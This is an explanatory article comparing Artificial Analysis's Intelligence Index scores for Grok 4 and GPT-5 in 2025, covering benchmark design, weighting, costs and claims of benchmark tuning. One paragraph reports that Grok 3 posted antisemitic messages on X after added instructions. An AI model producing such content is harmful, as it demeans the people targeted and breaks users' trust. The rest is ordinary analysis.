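# Artificial Analysis's scores for Grok 4 and GPT-5 at their launches in 2025

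## Artificial Analysis and its Intelligence Index in mid-2025

In July 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave xAI's language model Grok 4 a score of 73 on its Intelligence Index, the highest any model had reached. The company revised the index in August, days before it tested OpenAI's GPT-5. It ran GPT-5 at four settings, which control how much the model reasons before answering, and the scores ranged from 44 to 68.

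A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring AI models. The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of several benchmark scores, on a scale of 0 to 100. Artificial Analysis changes the mix of benchmarks as models improve and gives each mix a version number. Grok 4 scored 73 on version 2.0, which the company used from 11 February to 4 August 2025. The difference between that score and a 68 on a later version is not useful, because the two versions use different mixes.

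### The company and what it measures

Micah Hill-Smith, the chief executive, and George Cameron, the chief product officer, started Artificial Analysis in 2023, according to AI Engineer's *AI benchmarking and evaluation*. Hill-Smith was building a multi-step legal research assistant and wanted to use the smallest model that could handle each step. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview with both founders, he recalls that almost nobody was testing models independently, let alone weighing their quality against speed and cost. The website launched in January 2024 as a side project. Two years later, the company had just over 20 people.

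The site shows each model's intelligence, speed and price together. Speed and price are both based on tokens, the units of text that models read and write, each about three-quarters of an English word. Labs charge by the token for access through an API, the interface that developers and Artificial Analysis use to send questions to a model. Speed is the number of output tokens per second. Price is in dollars per million tokens, and Artificial Analysis averages the input and output prices, weighting them three to one.

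Reasoning models use far more tokens than other models for the same question because they write out intermediate working before they answer, and the customer pays for that working as output. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q2 2025* (2025) reported that the average non-reasoning model used about 10 million output tokens in a run of index v2.0, while the average reasoning model used about 78 million. Grok 4 and GPT-5 are both reasoning models, and GPT-5's API lets the customer choose how much working to pay for.

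When labs launch a model, they choose which benchmark scores to publish and how to put the questions to the model. Hill-Smith gives the example of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. He says Google gave the model 32 worked examples in every topic to beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When the leading models are a few points apart, a choice like that can account for the whole lead. An outside tester removes this advantage by asking every model the same questions in the same way. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes a similar case for independent testing but grants that benchmarks alone are not enough to judge a model.

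### The seven benchmarks of v2.0

Three of the seven benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, two test programming and two test competition mathematics. All seven came from outside the company. The grading details below come mostly from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which still includes entries for benchmarks that the index has since dropped.

- MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test across 14 fields of knowledge, with up to ten options per question, as *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) puts its size at about 12,000 questions. A script picks the chosen letter out of the model's reply and checks it against the key. Blind guessing earns about 10%.
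- GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to resist a web search. Its makers picked them out of a larger set because experts got them right and most non-experts got them wrong. *SOD* (2026) gives human scores of about 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, against 25% for guessing, though an expert score that low would fit the larger set better than a subset chosen for expert agreement. The grading works as for MMLU-Pro.
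- Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from subject specialists in dozens of fields, some multiple-choice and some with short written answers. Artificial Analysis uses the 2,158 that need no image. Since two correct answers can differ in wording, a second language model judges whether the reply matches the official answer. The exam's makers kept questions that defeated certain models of 2024, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the company advises against comparing those models directly with later ones.
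- LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and notes when each one appeared, so that testers can pick problems newer than a model's training data. The model writes a Python program, which passes or fails on test cases. Artificial Analysis kept the original prompt but dropped the system prompts, some of them specific to certain models, that the benchmark's own team uses.
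- SciCode asks for Python code that solves problems in scientific computing, one step at a time. The model gets background notes by scientists and the code for the earlier steps, then writes the next function. The score counts steps, so a model earns credit for part of a problem. Until September 2026 each script had 60 seconds to run, and slow but correct code failed.
- AIME 2024 is that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. It consists of two papers of 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 000 to 999. Guessing is hopeless, but with only 30 problems each one is worth 3.3 points. Students sat the papers in February 2024, so the answers had been on the web for well over a year when Grok 4 came out, and most leading models seem to have met the problems in training.
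- MATH-500 consists of 500 high-school competition problems from a larger collection called MATH. Artificial Analysis left no description of how it graded them. The usual method, which *INTELLECT-3* follows, is to extract the model's final answer from a marked box and check it by program.

The company's version history gives only dates for v2.0, so neither the weight of each benchmark nor a margin of error can be established for the version that produced Grok 4's 73. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) followed an equal-weighting formula when it rebuilt missing scores for v3.0, which came into force in September 2025. That formula is a poor guide to v2.0's weights, because the version history lists new weightings at every step between the two versions.

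The index is *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₇*s*₇, where each *s* is a model's score on a benchmark, each *w* is that benchmark's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The gap between two models on the index is the sum of their gaps on each benchmark, each multiplied by that benchmark's weight. With seven equal weights, a model would need to gain seven points on one benchmark to gain one point on the index.

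This matters because some benchmarks become saturated, meaning that top models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. A saturated benchmark adds nearly the same amount to every leading model's index score, so the gaps between them come mostly from harder tests. The order in which Artificial Analysis later dropped the seven benchmarks is a rough guide to which were harder. It dropped MATH-500 and AIME 2024 in August 2025, MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench in January 2026, GPQA Diamond in September 2026, and Humanity's Last Exam and SciCode that October. VentureBeat attributed the January overhaul to tests going out of date almost as fast as models improve. The lead at the top of v2.0 therefore probably depended much more on Humanity's Last Exam and SciCode than on school mathematics.

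### How the company ran the tests

The evidence on test conditions comes from the entries for retired benchmarks and from accounts given around the end of 2025, when v3.0 was in use. The basic design seems to have stayed the same across versions, but the details for v2.0 are partly inferred.

Artificial Analysis gave every model the same prompt. For multiple-choice questions, this was a short instruction to answer and finish with a line such as "Answer: A". The prompt included no worked examples (zero-shot), and only the model's first answer in each run counted (pass@1). When the company ran a benchmark several times, the score was the share of correct answers across all runs.

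Extracting a model's answer can be difficult because the model may give the right answer in the wrong format. For multiple choice, the company's script first looks for the "Answer:" line. If there is none, it tries eight fallback patterns, such as a letter in a box or a letter alone at the end, and takes the last match in case the model corrected itself. For AIME 2025, which succeeded AIME 2024 in the index, a script compares the model's answer with the correct one as mathematical expressions, with the language model Llama 3.3 70B as a backup. The company presumably checked AIME 2024 answers the same way.

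GPT-4o was the judge for Humanity's Last Exam until August 2026, so, going by the version history, an OpenAI model graded part of the work of both xAI's and OpenAI's models in the summer of 2025. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judges on three benchmarks, most models moved by less than a point on the index, and the largest rise was 2.7 points. That was a later version of the index with different weights, but the result suggests that the choice of judge could not have made a weak model look strong, though it might have reversed the order of two models with similar scores.

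Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Hill-Smith said in the Latent Space interview that Artificial Analysis runs reasoning models at the temperatures their own labs suggest. This is a small exception to identical treatment, and a sensible one, since a model can do badly at a setting its makers never intended. Any randomness makes a model's score vary between runs, and the variation is large on a short test. If a model gets 90% of AIME problems right on average, its score on a single pass through the 30 problems has a standard deviation of up to 5.5 points. Averaging ten passes, the number Artificial Analysis lists for AIME 2025, brings that below 2.

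Hill-Smith said the company chooses the number of repeat runs to give the whole index a margin of error of plus or minus one point at 95% confidence, and *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* cites a similar figure for v3.0. If v2.0 was as precise, the margin of error for the difference between two models was about 1.4 points, so a two-point lead was unlikely to be due to chance. This margin covers only variation between runs, not the larger question of whether seven other benchmarks, or the same seven weighted differently, would have put the models in the same order.

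### What "independent" means here

Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, and Hill-Smith says "no one pays to be on the website". Its income comes from companies that want advice on choosing AI and from AI developers that want private benchmarking. In mid-2025 it sold a subscription with quarterly reports, data and workshops. By the autumn, Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q3 2025* (2025) advertised subscriptions from $3,000 a quarter and an "AI Launch Support" service offering "trusted performance metrics, brand assets, and independent validation". Artificial Analysis also invites model labs to ask about private benchmarking and launch support on its page for business customers. A lab can therefore be a paying customer in the same month that Artificial Analysis adds its model to the public ranking.

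The investors have ties to the industry too. Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross backed the company through AI Grant, their programme for AI start-ups, and some other start-ups in the programme use the site heavily. Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, is also an investor, which is a potential conflict of interest when DeepLearning.AI's articles praise independent benchmarking.

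Labs also give Artificial Analysis early access to models through private endpoints, which are API addresses closed to the public. A lab could put a stronger model behind the private endpoint than the one it sells. To guard against this, the company follows what its founders call a mystery shopper policy. It opens accounts under other names and repeats the tests on the public service, where the lab cannot recognise it. Hill-Smith says the labs know about this and none has objected, because each wants to be sure that its rivals cannot cheat.

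That protects the tester against the labs, but it doesn't address the tester's own interest in staying on good terms with the companies that supply early access and buy its services. A better safeguard in mid-2025 was that all seven benchmarks in v2.0 were other people's work and the company publishes its prompts, so a sceptic could in principle repeat the tests, though the cost is an obstacle. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* gives the price of OpenAI's o1-pro, an expensive reasoning model of early 2025, as $600 per million output tokens. At that price, the 78 million tokens of an average reasoning model's run would cost nearly $47,000.

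### The company's case for the index, and its limits

Artificial Analysis describes the index as "a more useful synthesis comparison between language models than any other metric", but warns on the same page that it has limitations and may not apply directly to every use. In the interview, Hill-Smith more modestly calls it the best single number for how smart a model is, and says the rest of the website exists because one number cannot fully describe a model.

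Some of V2.0's limits come from its choice of tests. It consisted of questions with right answers and short programs to write. It had no multi-step tasks using tools, such as operating a command line. Artificial Analysis added tests of that kind only in September 2025.

Hill-Smith's main worry is that labs work towards whatever the index measures. A research team that knows which tests everyone watches can find legitimate ways to improve on them without training on the test questions, and the gains may not carry over to other tasks. His example is competition mathematics. Models have become exceptional at it, but it is only partly relevant to everyday coding work. The concern applies strongly to v2.0, because three of its seven benchmarks drew on competitions. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 consisted of competition mathematics, and LiveCodeBench drew on programming contests.

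The scoring also rewarded guessing. A wrong answer was penalized no more than an admission of ignorance, so a model that always guessed would do at least as well as an equally knowledgeable one that sometimes declined to answer. Hill-Smith conceded that his company was partly to blame, because its definition of intelligence had not until then included a penalty for confident errors.

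## Grok 4 in July 2025: first place with 73

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 late on 9 July 2025 in a livestream built around benchmark records, as Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reported. Artificial Analysis had early access to the model and published its own score the next day. Grok 4 scored 73, ahead of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both at 70. DeepSeek's R1 0528 had 68 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus had 64. xAI had never led the index before.

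That comparison left out o3-pro, a version of o3 that uses more computation per answer. Artificial Analysis gave o3-pro 71 in its report on the second quarter, so Grok 4 led its closest rival by two points, not three. A true two-point lead would be outside the index's likely margin of error, but the scores are rounded. The unrounded scores could be 72.6 and 71.4, and chance could explain a gap that small. Chance is less likely to explain the three-point lead over o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

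### Where the three points came from

Design for Online's *xAI*, a page that republishes Artificial Analysis's data, lists Grok 4's scores on all seven benchmarks. *HEARTS* (2026) lists five of the seven for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It studies how language models reason about health data and borrows the index's method.

| Benchmark | Grok 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 87.7 | 84 | 3.7 |
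| Humanity's Last Exam | 23.9 | 21 | 2.9 |
| SciCode | 45.7 | 43 | 2.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 81.9 | 80 | 1.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 86.6 | 86 | 0.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 94.3 | – | – |
| MATH-500 | 99 | – | – |

In round numbers, Grok 4 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by four points on GPQA Diamond and three on Humanity's Last Exam. If all seven benchmarks had equal weight, those two gaps would add (4 + 3) / 7 = 1 point to Grok 4's lead on the index. The other three gaps in the table bring the total to about 1.7. The remaining 1.3 points would require a combined lead of about nine points on the two mathematics tests, equivalent to roughly three more AIME problems out of 30. Rounding makes this a loose estimate, but the mathematics tests may have contributed more to the lead than their closeness to saturation would suggest.

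The plain average of Grok 4's scores is 74.2, which rounds to 74 rather than 73, so equal weights look unlikely unless the company reran some of the tests later. The actual weights are unpublished. One scheme that gives 73 puts half the weight on the three knowledge tests and a quarter each on programming and mathematics. Under that scheme, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam would account for 1.2 points of the lead instead of 1. Plenty of other schemes would also give 73, and one model's scores aren't enough to identify the right one.

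In Artificial Analysis's tests, Grok 4 came behind OpenAI's o4-mini on SciCode and tied with Claude 4 Opus on MMLU-Pro, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. Claude 4 Opus was nine points lower on the index, so the overall ranking would have been little help to anyone who cared mainly about the kind of knowledge MMLU-Pro tests.

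### Price, speed and the version tested

Grok 4 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, or $6 on Artificial Analysis's three-to-one average of input and output prices. In *Grok 4*, a blog post from the day after the launch, the software developer Simon Willison noted that Claude Sonnet 4 cost the same and that Grok 4's price doubled for inputs above 128,000 tokens. Customers also paid for the model's reasoning, which Willison pointed out they could neither see nor turn off.

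Running the index on an average reasoning model takes 78 million output tokens and about 5 million input tokens, which would cost nearly $1,200 at these prices. Grok 4's run probably cost more, because it tended to use a lot of tokens per question.

Grok 4 generated 73 tokens per second in Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with 68 for Claude 4 Opus and 374 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter Google model. At that speed, an answer with 10,000 tokens of working would take over two minutes, and it would cost 15 cents. The speed and the index score are both 73 by coincidence, which is confusing because the 73 on Artificial Analysis's *Grok 4* page today seems to be the speed.

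Artificial Analysis tested Grok 4 through xAI's API. The Grok that answers people on X, Musk's social network, may behave differently because xAI adds written instructions. Days before the launch, Grok 3 posted antisemitic messages on X, and the explanation on Grok's account blamed added instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend. Willison also quotes a developer who doubted that instructions alone could make a well-made model behave this way. The seven benchmarks don't test for this kind of behaviour.

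### Humanity's Last Exam: 24% or 44.4%

At the launch, xAI advertised a score of 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, while Artificial Analysis reported 24%. Both figures can be right because they describe different systems tested under different conditions. xAI's 44.4% is for Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of the model on the same question in parallel. According to Musk, the copies then settle on an answer by "comparing notes" rather than by majority vote. Heavy could also run Python code and search the web. Artificial Analysis tested the standard model, without tools, on the exam's text-only questions.

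The scores below include both Artificial Analysis's result and xAI's own, as given in xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) and Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'*.

| Tester | Model | Tools | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Grok 4 | None | Text only | 24% |
| xAI | Grok 4 | None | Full exam | 25.4% |
| xAI | Grok 4 | Code and web | Full exam | 38.6% |
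| xAI | Grok 4 Heavy | Code and web | Full exam | 44.4% |
| xAI | Grok 4 Heavy | Code and web | Text only | 50.7% |

Tools account for most of the difference. They raised the standard model's score by about 13 points, and switching to Heavy added about 6 more. The remaining 1.5 points separate the two testers' results for the standard model without tools. The text-only restriction probably doesn't explain these 1.5 points, since Heavy scored higher without the image questions. The gap might come from differences in prompts, grading or the exact set of questions, or from chance.

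The choice of conditions matters even more when comparing Grok 4 with its rivals. In xAI's chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 26.9% with tools, 17.5 points behind Heavy. Without tools or parallel copies, Grok 4's lead was 3.8 points in xAI's own figures and about 3 in Artificial Analysis's test. The independent test therefore confirmed that Grok 4 was ahead on this exam, but by much less than xAI advertised. Heavy's result gives some indication of what a customer could get from the $300-a-month subscription that included it, but it is a poor guide to the $30 version.

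Reporters and bloggers had trouble distinguishing the versions. Willison wrote that he couldn't tell whether xAI's benchmark results were for Grok 4 or for Heavy. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* gives Heavy's 44.4% as a score without tools, which contradicts both xAI and Scientific American. Scientific American also noted that xAI's results had not yet appeared on the exam's official leaderboard.

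### How the score spread

Willison called Artificial Analysis's post the most interesting independent analysis he had seen so far and quoted its scores in full. The trade site OODA Loop reprinted the post as a news brief, *xAI gave us early access to Grok 4*. Its full headline also called Grok 4 "the leading AI model", repeating the testing company's own words without outside comment.

Scientific American was more restrained and wrote that Grok 4 was "slightly ahead" of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini at its high setting. Its account of the index left out o3 and o3-pro. The Batch reported Grok 4's rank on individual benchmarks instead of the index score, which gives readers a better idea of what the model is good at.

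Artificial Analysis also put Grok 4 first in its report on the second quarter, although the model came out nine days after the quarter ended, and wrote that "OpenAI loses frontier for the first time". The top of the ranking was crowded, with models from xAI, OpenAI and Google in the first five places. All of this coverage relies on one company's test run, so the outlets that repeated the 73 add no evidence for it.

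### Was Grok 4 tuned to the tests?

After seeing the index scores, one commentator complained that the top models were "basically all the same", and another replied that a three-point rise is worth a lot. Three points is more than the likely noise between runs, and on a long test it can mean many more correct answers, but users might not notice the difference. Many people who tried Grok 4 that week did not find it the best model available.

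Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about how labs train language models, called Grok 4 "benchmaxxed", meaning that xAI had pushed it to do well on benchmarks at the expense of general usefulness. He still thought it was impressive, but saw no need for people to start using it. The economist Alex Tabarrok spent about an hour with the model and concluded that it was overfitted, with weaker reasoning than o3 and Gemini 2.5 and much weaker writing.

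xAI's description of the training makes the charge plausible. The company relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. xAI wrote that it did this at the scale of pretraining, the first and usually much larger stage in which a model learns from text. It used a cluster of 200,000 GPUs and "verifiable" problems, whose answers a computer can check. These had been mostly mathematics and code, and xAI extended them to many more subjects. All seven tests in v2.0 had checkable answers too. A model with this training could become very good at exam questions without becoming equally good at a vague request for advice. xAI half conceded the point when it listed, among its next steps, moving from "verifiable rewards in controlled domains" to complex real-world problems.

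This accusation is milder than that of training on the test questions themselves, for which there is little evidence. Design for Online lists 94.3% for Grok 4 on AIME 2024 and 92.7% on AIME 2025, a difference of half a problem. If the model had relied on memorised answers to the 2024 exam, one would expect a bigger drop on the 2025 exam. This comparison is weak evidence, though, because the 2025 answers had also been online for about five months when Grok 4 launched.

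Other groups' tests gave mixed results. The most favourable was Grok 4's 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the model must work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. The previous best was about 8.6%, by Claude Opus 4. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, told Scientific American that his organisation had confirmed the result on problems xAI had never had access to. Grok 4 therefore couldn't have memorised the answers. It may have been trained on similar puzzles, but if so, the skill carried over to new ones.

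Grok 4 also came first on Deep Research Bench, which tests web research. It did especially well at finding a number and checking a claim, and less well at gathering evidence. In xAI's published results for Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, it finished with an average of $4,694, against $2,077 for Claude Opus 4 and $844 for humans. Running a business is very different from answering exam questions, so a model that was only good at exams should have done worse.

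The research group Epoch AI measured 12–14% for Grok 4 on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, behind the smaller o4-mini's 19%. This result probably casts the most doubt on the 73, because Grok 4 had scored 99% on MATH-500, a mathematics test in the index. Grok 4 also came fourth on a programming test from the coding tool Aider, behind o3-pro, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Grok 4's worst result came from Yupp, a site where people compare models on their own requests. After about 6,000 uses, it ranked 66th, below even Grok 3. Yupp blamed the model's slowness, but GPT-4.5 was also very slow and had the site's highest score. Users' ratings also reflect tone and formatting, and complaints about Grok 4's writing were common. A model can rank low on Yupp and still score high on questions that have right answers, but given Grok 4's rank, the 73 was a bad reason to expect that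 people would enjoy using it.

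## GPT-5 in August 2025: a revised index and four scores for one model

Less than four weeks after Grok 4's launch, Artificial Analysis replaced the version of its index on which the model had scored 73. According to the company's version history, v2.1 dropped AIME 2024 and MATH-500 on 5 August 2025 and added AIME 2025 and IFBench, a test of following instructions. On 6 August, v2.2 added AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August.

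### The new tests

AIME 2025 is the same contest a year later. It was barely harder for Grok 4, but GPT-5 was less likely to have memorised it. GPT-5's stated knowledge cutoff is September 2024, a little over four months before students sat the 2025 papers. It may still have seen the problems, since labs can use newer material in the later stages of training.

IFBench tests whether a model follows exact instructions about the form of its output, such as a word limit. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes its 58 constraints as checkable by a program and "out-of-domain", meaning unlike the ones models are usually trained on. The company gives each model 294 questions and grades the replies by rule, without another language model as judge. No test in v2.0 was designed to measure this skill. IFBench stayed in the index until June 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it because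 of saturation.

In AA-LCR, the model receives a set of documents totalling about 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 words, and a question that no single passage answers. For example, the model might have to compare a financial measure across several companies' reports. The test has 100 questions on 30 sets of documents, and 63 of the questions are about company documents.

Artificial Analysis (2025) hired more than a dozen undergraduates to write and check the questions. The writers tried their drafts on three weaker models, including GPT-4o-mini, to check that they were hard enough. The company left the leading models out of this step to avoid biasing the questions against any of them. Human testers typically got 40–60% right at the first attempt, and each question was answered correctly by at least one of them. Before GPT-5, the top scores were 69% for o3, 68% for Grok 4 and 67% for a reasoning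 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. The judge was probably another version of the same Qwen model, which, according to the version history, the company replaced as judge in August 2026.

Artificial Analysis created AA-LCR itself, whereas all seven benchmarks in v2.0 came from outside the company. It was now writing part of the test as well as scoring it, but OpenAI could hardly have tuned GPT-5 to questions that were released two days before the model.

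### Lower scores for the same models

| Model | v2.0 (July) | After the revision (August) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 73 | 68 | −5 |
| o3 | 70 | 67 | −3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 65 | −5 |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 | 68 | 59 | −9 |

Of the August scores here, only R1's 59 comes directly from Artificial Analysis. The company's *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025) reported it on 6 August, the day v2.2 replaced v2.1, so it could belong to either version. The other three scores are second-hand. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-5 beats Gemini and Grok in tests* also lists 68 for Grok 4. Artificial Analysis' launch article, *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025), describes a GPT-5 score of 67 as close to o3's. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 65 is the least certain of the four.

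The index had changed its tests; the models had not become worse. Version 2.2 dropped two tests on which Grok 4 had scored 99 and 94.3, and added AIME 2025 (92.7), AA-LCR (68) and IFBench. If all eight tests had equal weight, Grok 4's index score of 68 means that its eight scores add up to about 544. The other seven add up to 486.5, which leaves about 57 for IFBench, or between 53 and 62 allowing for rounding. Replacing two scores in the nineties with 68 and about 57 is enough to explain the drop in its index score.

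R1's score fell much more, and long documents may be part of the reason. When the company introduced AA-LCR, it noted that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that does not reason before answering, could beat DeepSeek R1 on the test.

Grok 4's lead over o3 had shrunk from three points to one before GPT-5 appeared. On the same version of the index, GPT-5 was level with Grok 4 or a point ahead, so the five-point gap between Grok 4's 73 in July and GPT-5's 68 does not show that GPT-5 was worse. Later versions lowered the numbers much further, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 (High)* now gives the same model 23.

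### The reasoning-effort setting

An API setting called reasoning effort lets developers control how much GPT-5 reasons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists four values: minimal, low, medium and high. Medium is the default. Minimal, the only new value, keeps reasoning to a minimum so that answers come back quickly.

The scores and comparisons below are from the company's launch article. The waiting times are from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5*, whose measurements date from 2026, so the waits at launch may have differed.

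| Reasoning effort | Index score | Compared with | Wait before the answer starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 68 | New top score | 51.6 seconds |
| Medium | 67 | Close to o3 | 28.4 seconds |
| Low | 64 | Between DeepSeek R1 and o3 | 10.5 seconds |
| Minimal | 44 | Close to GPT-4.1 | 2.8 seconds |

Going from minimal to low adds 20 points, most of the total gain, and about eight seconds of waiting. Going from medium, the default, to high adds another 23 seconds but only one point, which is within the index's likely margin of error.

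An average over eight benchmarks can obscure the tasks where extra reasoning effort helps. OpenAI found that reasoning above the low setting did little for simple retrieval from long inputs, but added "quite a few percentage points" on CharXiv Reasoning, a visual reasoning test. It advised developers to experiment with their own tasks.

The four scores cover only the API model. The 44 is for GPT-5 at minimal effort, which OpenAI stated is a different model from the non-reasoning one that gives quick replies in ChatGPT. ChatGPT chose between its models automatically, so none of the four scores describes ChatGPT as a whole.

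### 68 or 69?

Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5 a 68 at high effort in its launch article, but Tom's Guide reported 69 for GPT-5 and 68 for Grok 4. The Tom's Guide scores most likely come from an updated v2.2 chart. They don't match the next version of the index, v3.0, where GPT-5 scored 68 and Grok 4 scored 65.

Tom's Guide also listed GPT-5's medium setting second, ahead of Grok 4. A score of 67 would have put medium behind Grok 4's 68, so medium's score seems to have gone up as well. Artificial Analysis may have rerun or regraded some tests after it wrote the launch article, though that is a guess.

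On either figure, GPT-5 led Grok 4 by at most one point in rounded scores, a gap small enough to be due to chance. A rerun of both models could plausibly have put Grok 4 first, although the launch article announced "a new high for AI intelligence".

### Recalculating the medium score

Dataconomy's *GPT-5 (medium)*, a page of data credited to Artificial Analysis, lists all eight component scores for the medium setting. It leaves out some decimal points, so MMLU-Pro appears as 867%. The table shows the corrected numbers next to Grok 4's scores, most of which come from Design for Online's copy of Artificial Analysis's data.

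| Benchmark | GPT-5 (medium) | Grok 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.7 | 86.6 | +0.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.2 | 87.7 | −3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 23.5 | 23.9 | −0.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 70.3 | 81.9 | −11.6 |
| SciCode | 41.1 | 45.7 | −4.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 91.7 | 92.7 | −1.0 |
| IFBench | 70.6 | about 53–62 (estimate) | about +9 to +18 |
| AA-LCR | 72.8 | 68 | +4.8 |

The corrected scores look credible. OpenAI's own results for GPT-5 at high effort were 85.7 on GPQA Diamond, 24.8 on Humanity's Last Exam and 94.6 on AIME 2025. Each is one to three points above the medium-effort score in the table, about what one would expect from the higher setting.

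With equal weights, the index score for medium is:

(86.7 + 84.2 + 23.5 + 70.3 + 41.1 + 91.7 + 70.6 + 72.8) / 8 = 540.9 / 8 = 67.6

This rounds to 68, one more than in the launch article, but it fits the order Tom's Guide reported. Dataconomy last updated its data in March 2026, so the components may include changes made after launch.

Equal weighting is an assumption, because the version history lists "Updated weightings" under both August versions without giving the weights. The reported scores do rule out some alternatives. If the company had averaged the tests within five categories (knowledge, programming, mathematics, instructions and long documents) and then given each category a fifth of the total, GPT-5 medium would have scored 71, well above either reported figure. Equal weights come much closer, though other schemes could also give 67 or 68.

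### What the extra reasoning cost

GPT-5 was priced at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens at every reasoning setting. Higher settings cost more to run because more reasoning produces more output tokens. To complete the index, GPT-5 used 82 million output tokens at high effort, about 23 times the 3.5 million it used at minimal. The output cost $820 at high effort and $35 at minimal.

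The company said the 23-fold difference applied to both tokens and cost. The ratio of full costs should be somewhat lower, because input costs about the same at every setting. AA-LCR alone uses nearly 10 million input tokens, as each of its 100 questions comes with a full set of documents. At list price, that adds about $12 to each bill and lowers the ratio to about 18. The actual bills were probably higher, since the company's token and cost figures exclude repeat runs, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 (high) vs. GPT-5 (high)*.

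| Model | Output tokens for the index | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 0528 | 99 million | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 million | 65 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 82 million | 68 |
| o3 | 50 million | 67 |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 3.5 million | 44 |

GPT-5 at high effort used fewer tokens than Gemini 2.5 Pro or R1 and still scored higher. But it cost twice as much as o3 for one or two more points. o3's run cost about $400, at $8 per million output tokens. GPT-5 at medium effort would be a fairer comparison with o3 because their scores were so close, but the launch article doesn't give its token count. Dataconomy lists 42 million tokens for medium, but that number is from a later version of the index with different tests.

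In the same week as GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and run. It scored 58, which is 14 points more than GPT-5 at minimal effort, although the 58, like R1's 59, might be a v2.1 score. It used 21 million output tokens, which would cost about $14 at the median price of $0.69 per million among companies hosting it. That is less than half the cost of GPT-5 at minimal effort. GPT-5 at minimal effort makes more sense for someone who needs a reply to start almost at once, because gpt-oss-120b reasons before it answers.

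### Where GPT-5 was ahead and behind

GPT-5's clearest success was on long documents, where its high and medium settings took first and second place on AA-LCR. The medium setting scored 72.8% to o3's 69.3%, a real but modest improvement of three or four questions out of 100.

Grok 4 stayed ahead of GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond. Artificial Analysis scored Grok 4 at 87.7%, two points above even OpenAI's own figure of 85.7% for GPT-5 at high effort. Epoch AI also has Grok 4 ahead, by 87% to 86%. The test has only 198 questions, so one point is about two questions, and the two models were nearly equal on this kind of science question.

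The strangest result was on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 scored lower at high effort than at medium. Even its medium-effort score of 70.3 was more than 11 points behind Grok 4 and about 10 behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's other programming results. On Aider polyglot, a code-editing test, OpenAI reported 88% for GPT-5 and 79.6% for o3.

One possible explanation is formatting. The script that Artificial Analysis published for LiveCodeBench looks for code inside a block labelled as Python, so it would have missed any correct program that GPT-5 presented in another way. Longer reasoning might also have led the model to wrong answers on some problems, or chance might have reversed the order of two similar scores. There is no direct evidence for any of these explanations.

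It isn't clear whether the company corrected the result. The version history lists no correction, but it records changes to the index and its grading, so it might not include a rerun of one model. Dataconomy still listed 70.3 for medium in March 2026, two months after the company dropped LiveCodeBench from the index, so the company seems not to have changed that score, at least.

The low LiveCodeBench score also affects how far the revision explains GPT-5's first place. On the five tests that v2.0 and v2.2 share, Grok 4's scores total 20 points more than those of GPT-5 at medium effort. GPT-5 made up the difference on IFBench and AA-LCR, the two new kinds of test.

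GPT-5 at medium effort would probably have scored below Grok 4 on version 2.0 of the index. Using the 99.1 that Dataconomy reports for MATH-500, and assuming a perfect score on AIME 2024, its unweighted average over the seven old tests would have been 72.1, compared with 74.2 for Grok 4. High effort might not have closed that gap either, since it scored only about a point higher than medium on version 2.2. But LiveCodeBench accounts for 11.6 of the 20 points by which medium trailed Grok 4. If medium had matched Grok 4 on that test, its best possible average would have been 73.8, only 0.4 points below Grok 4's.

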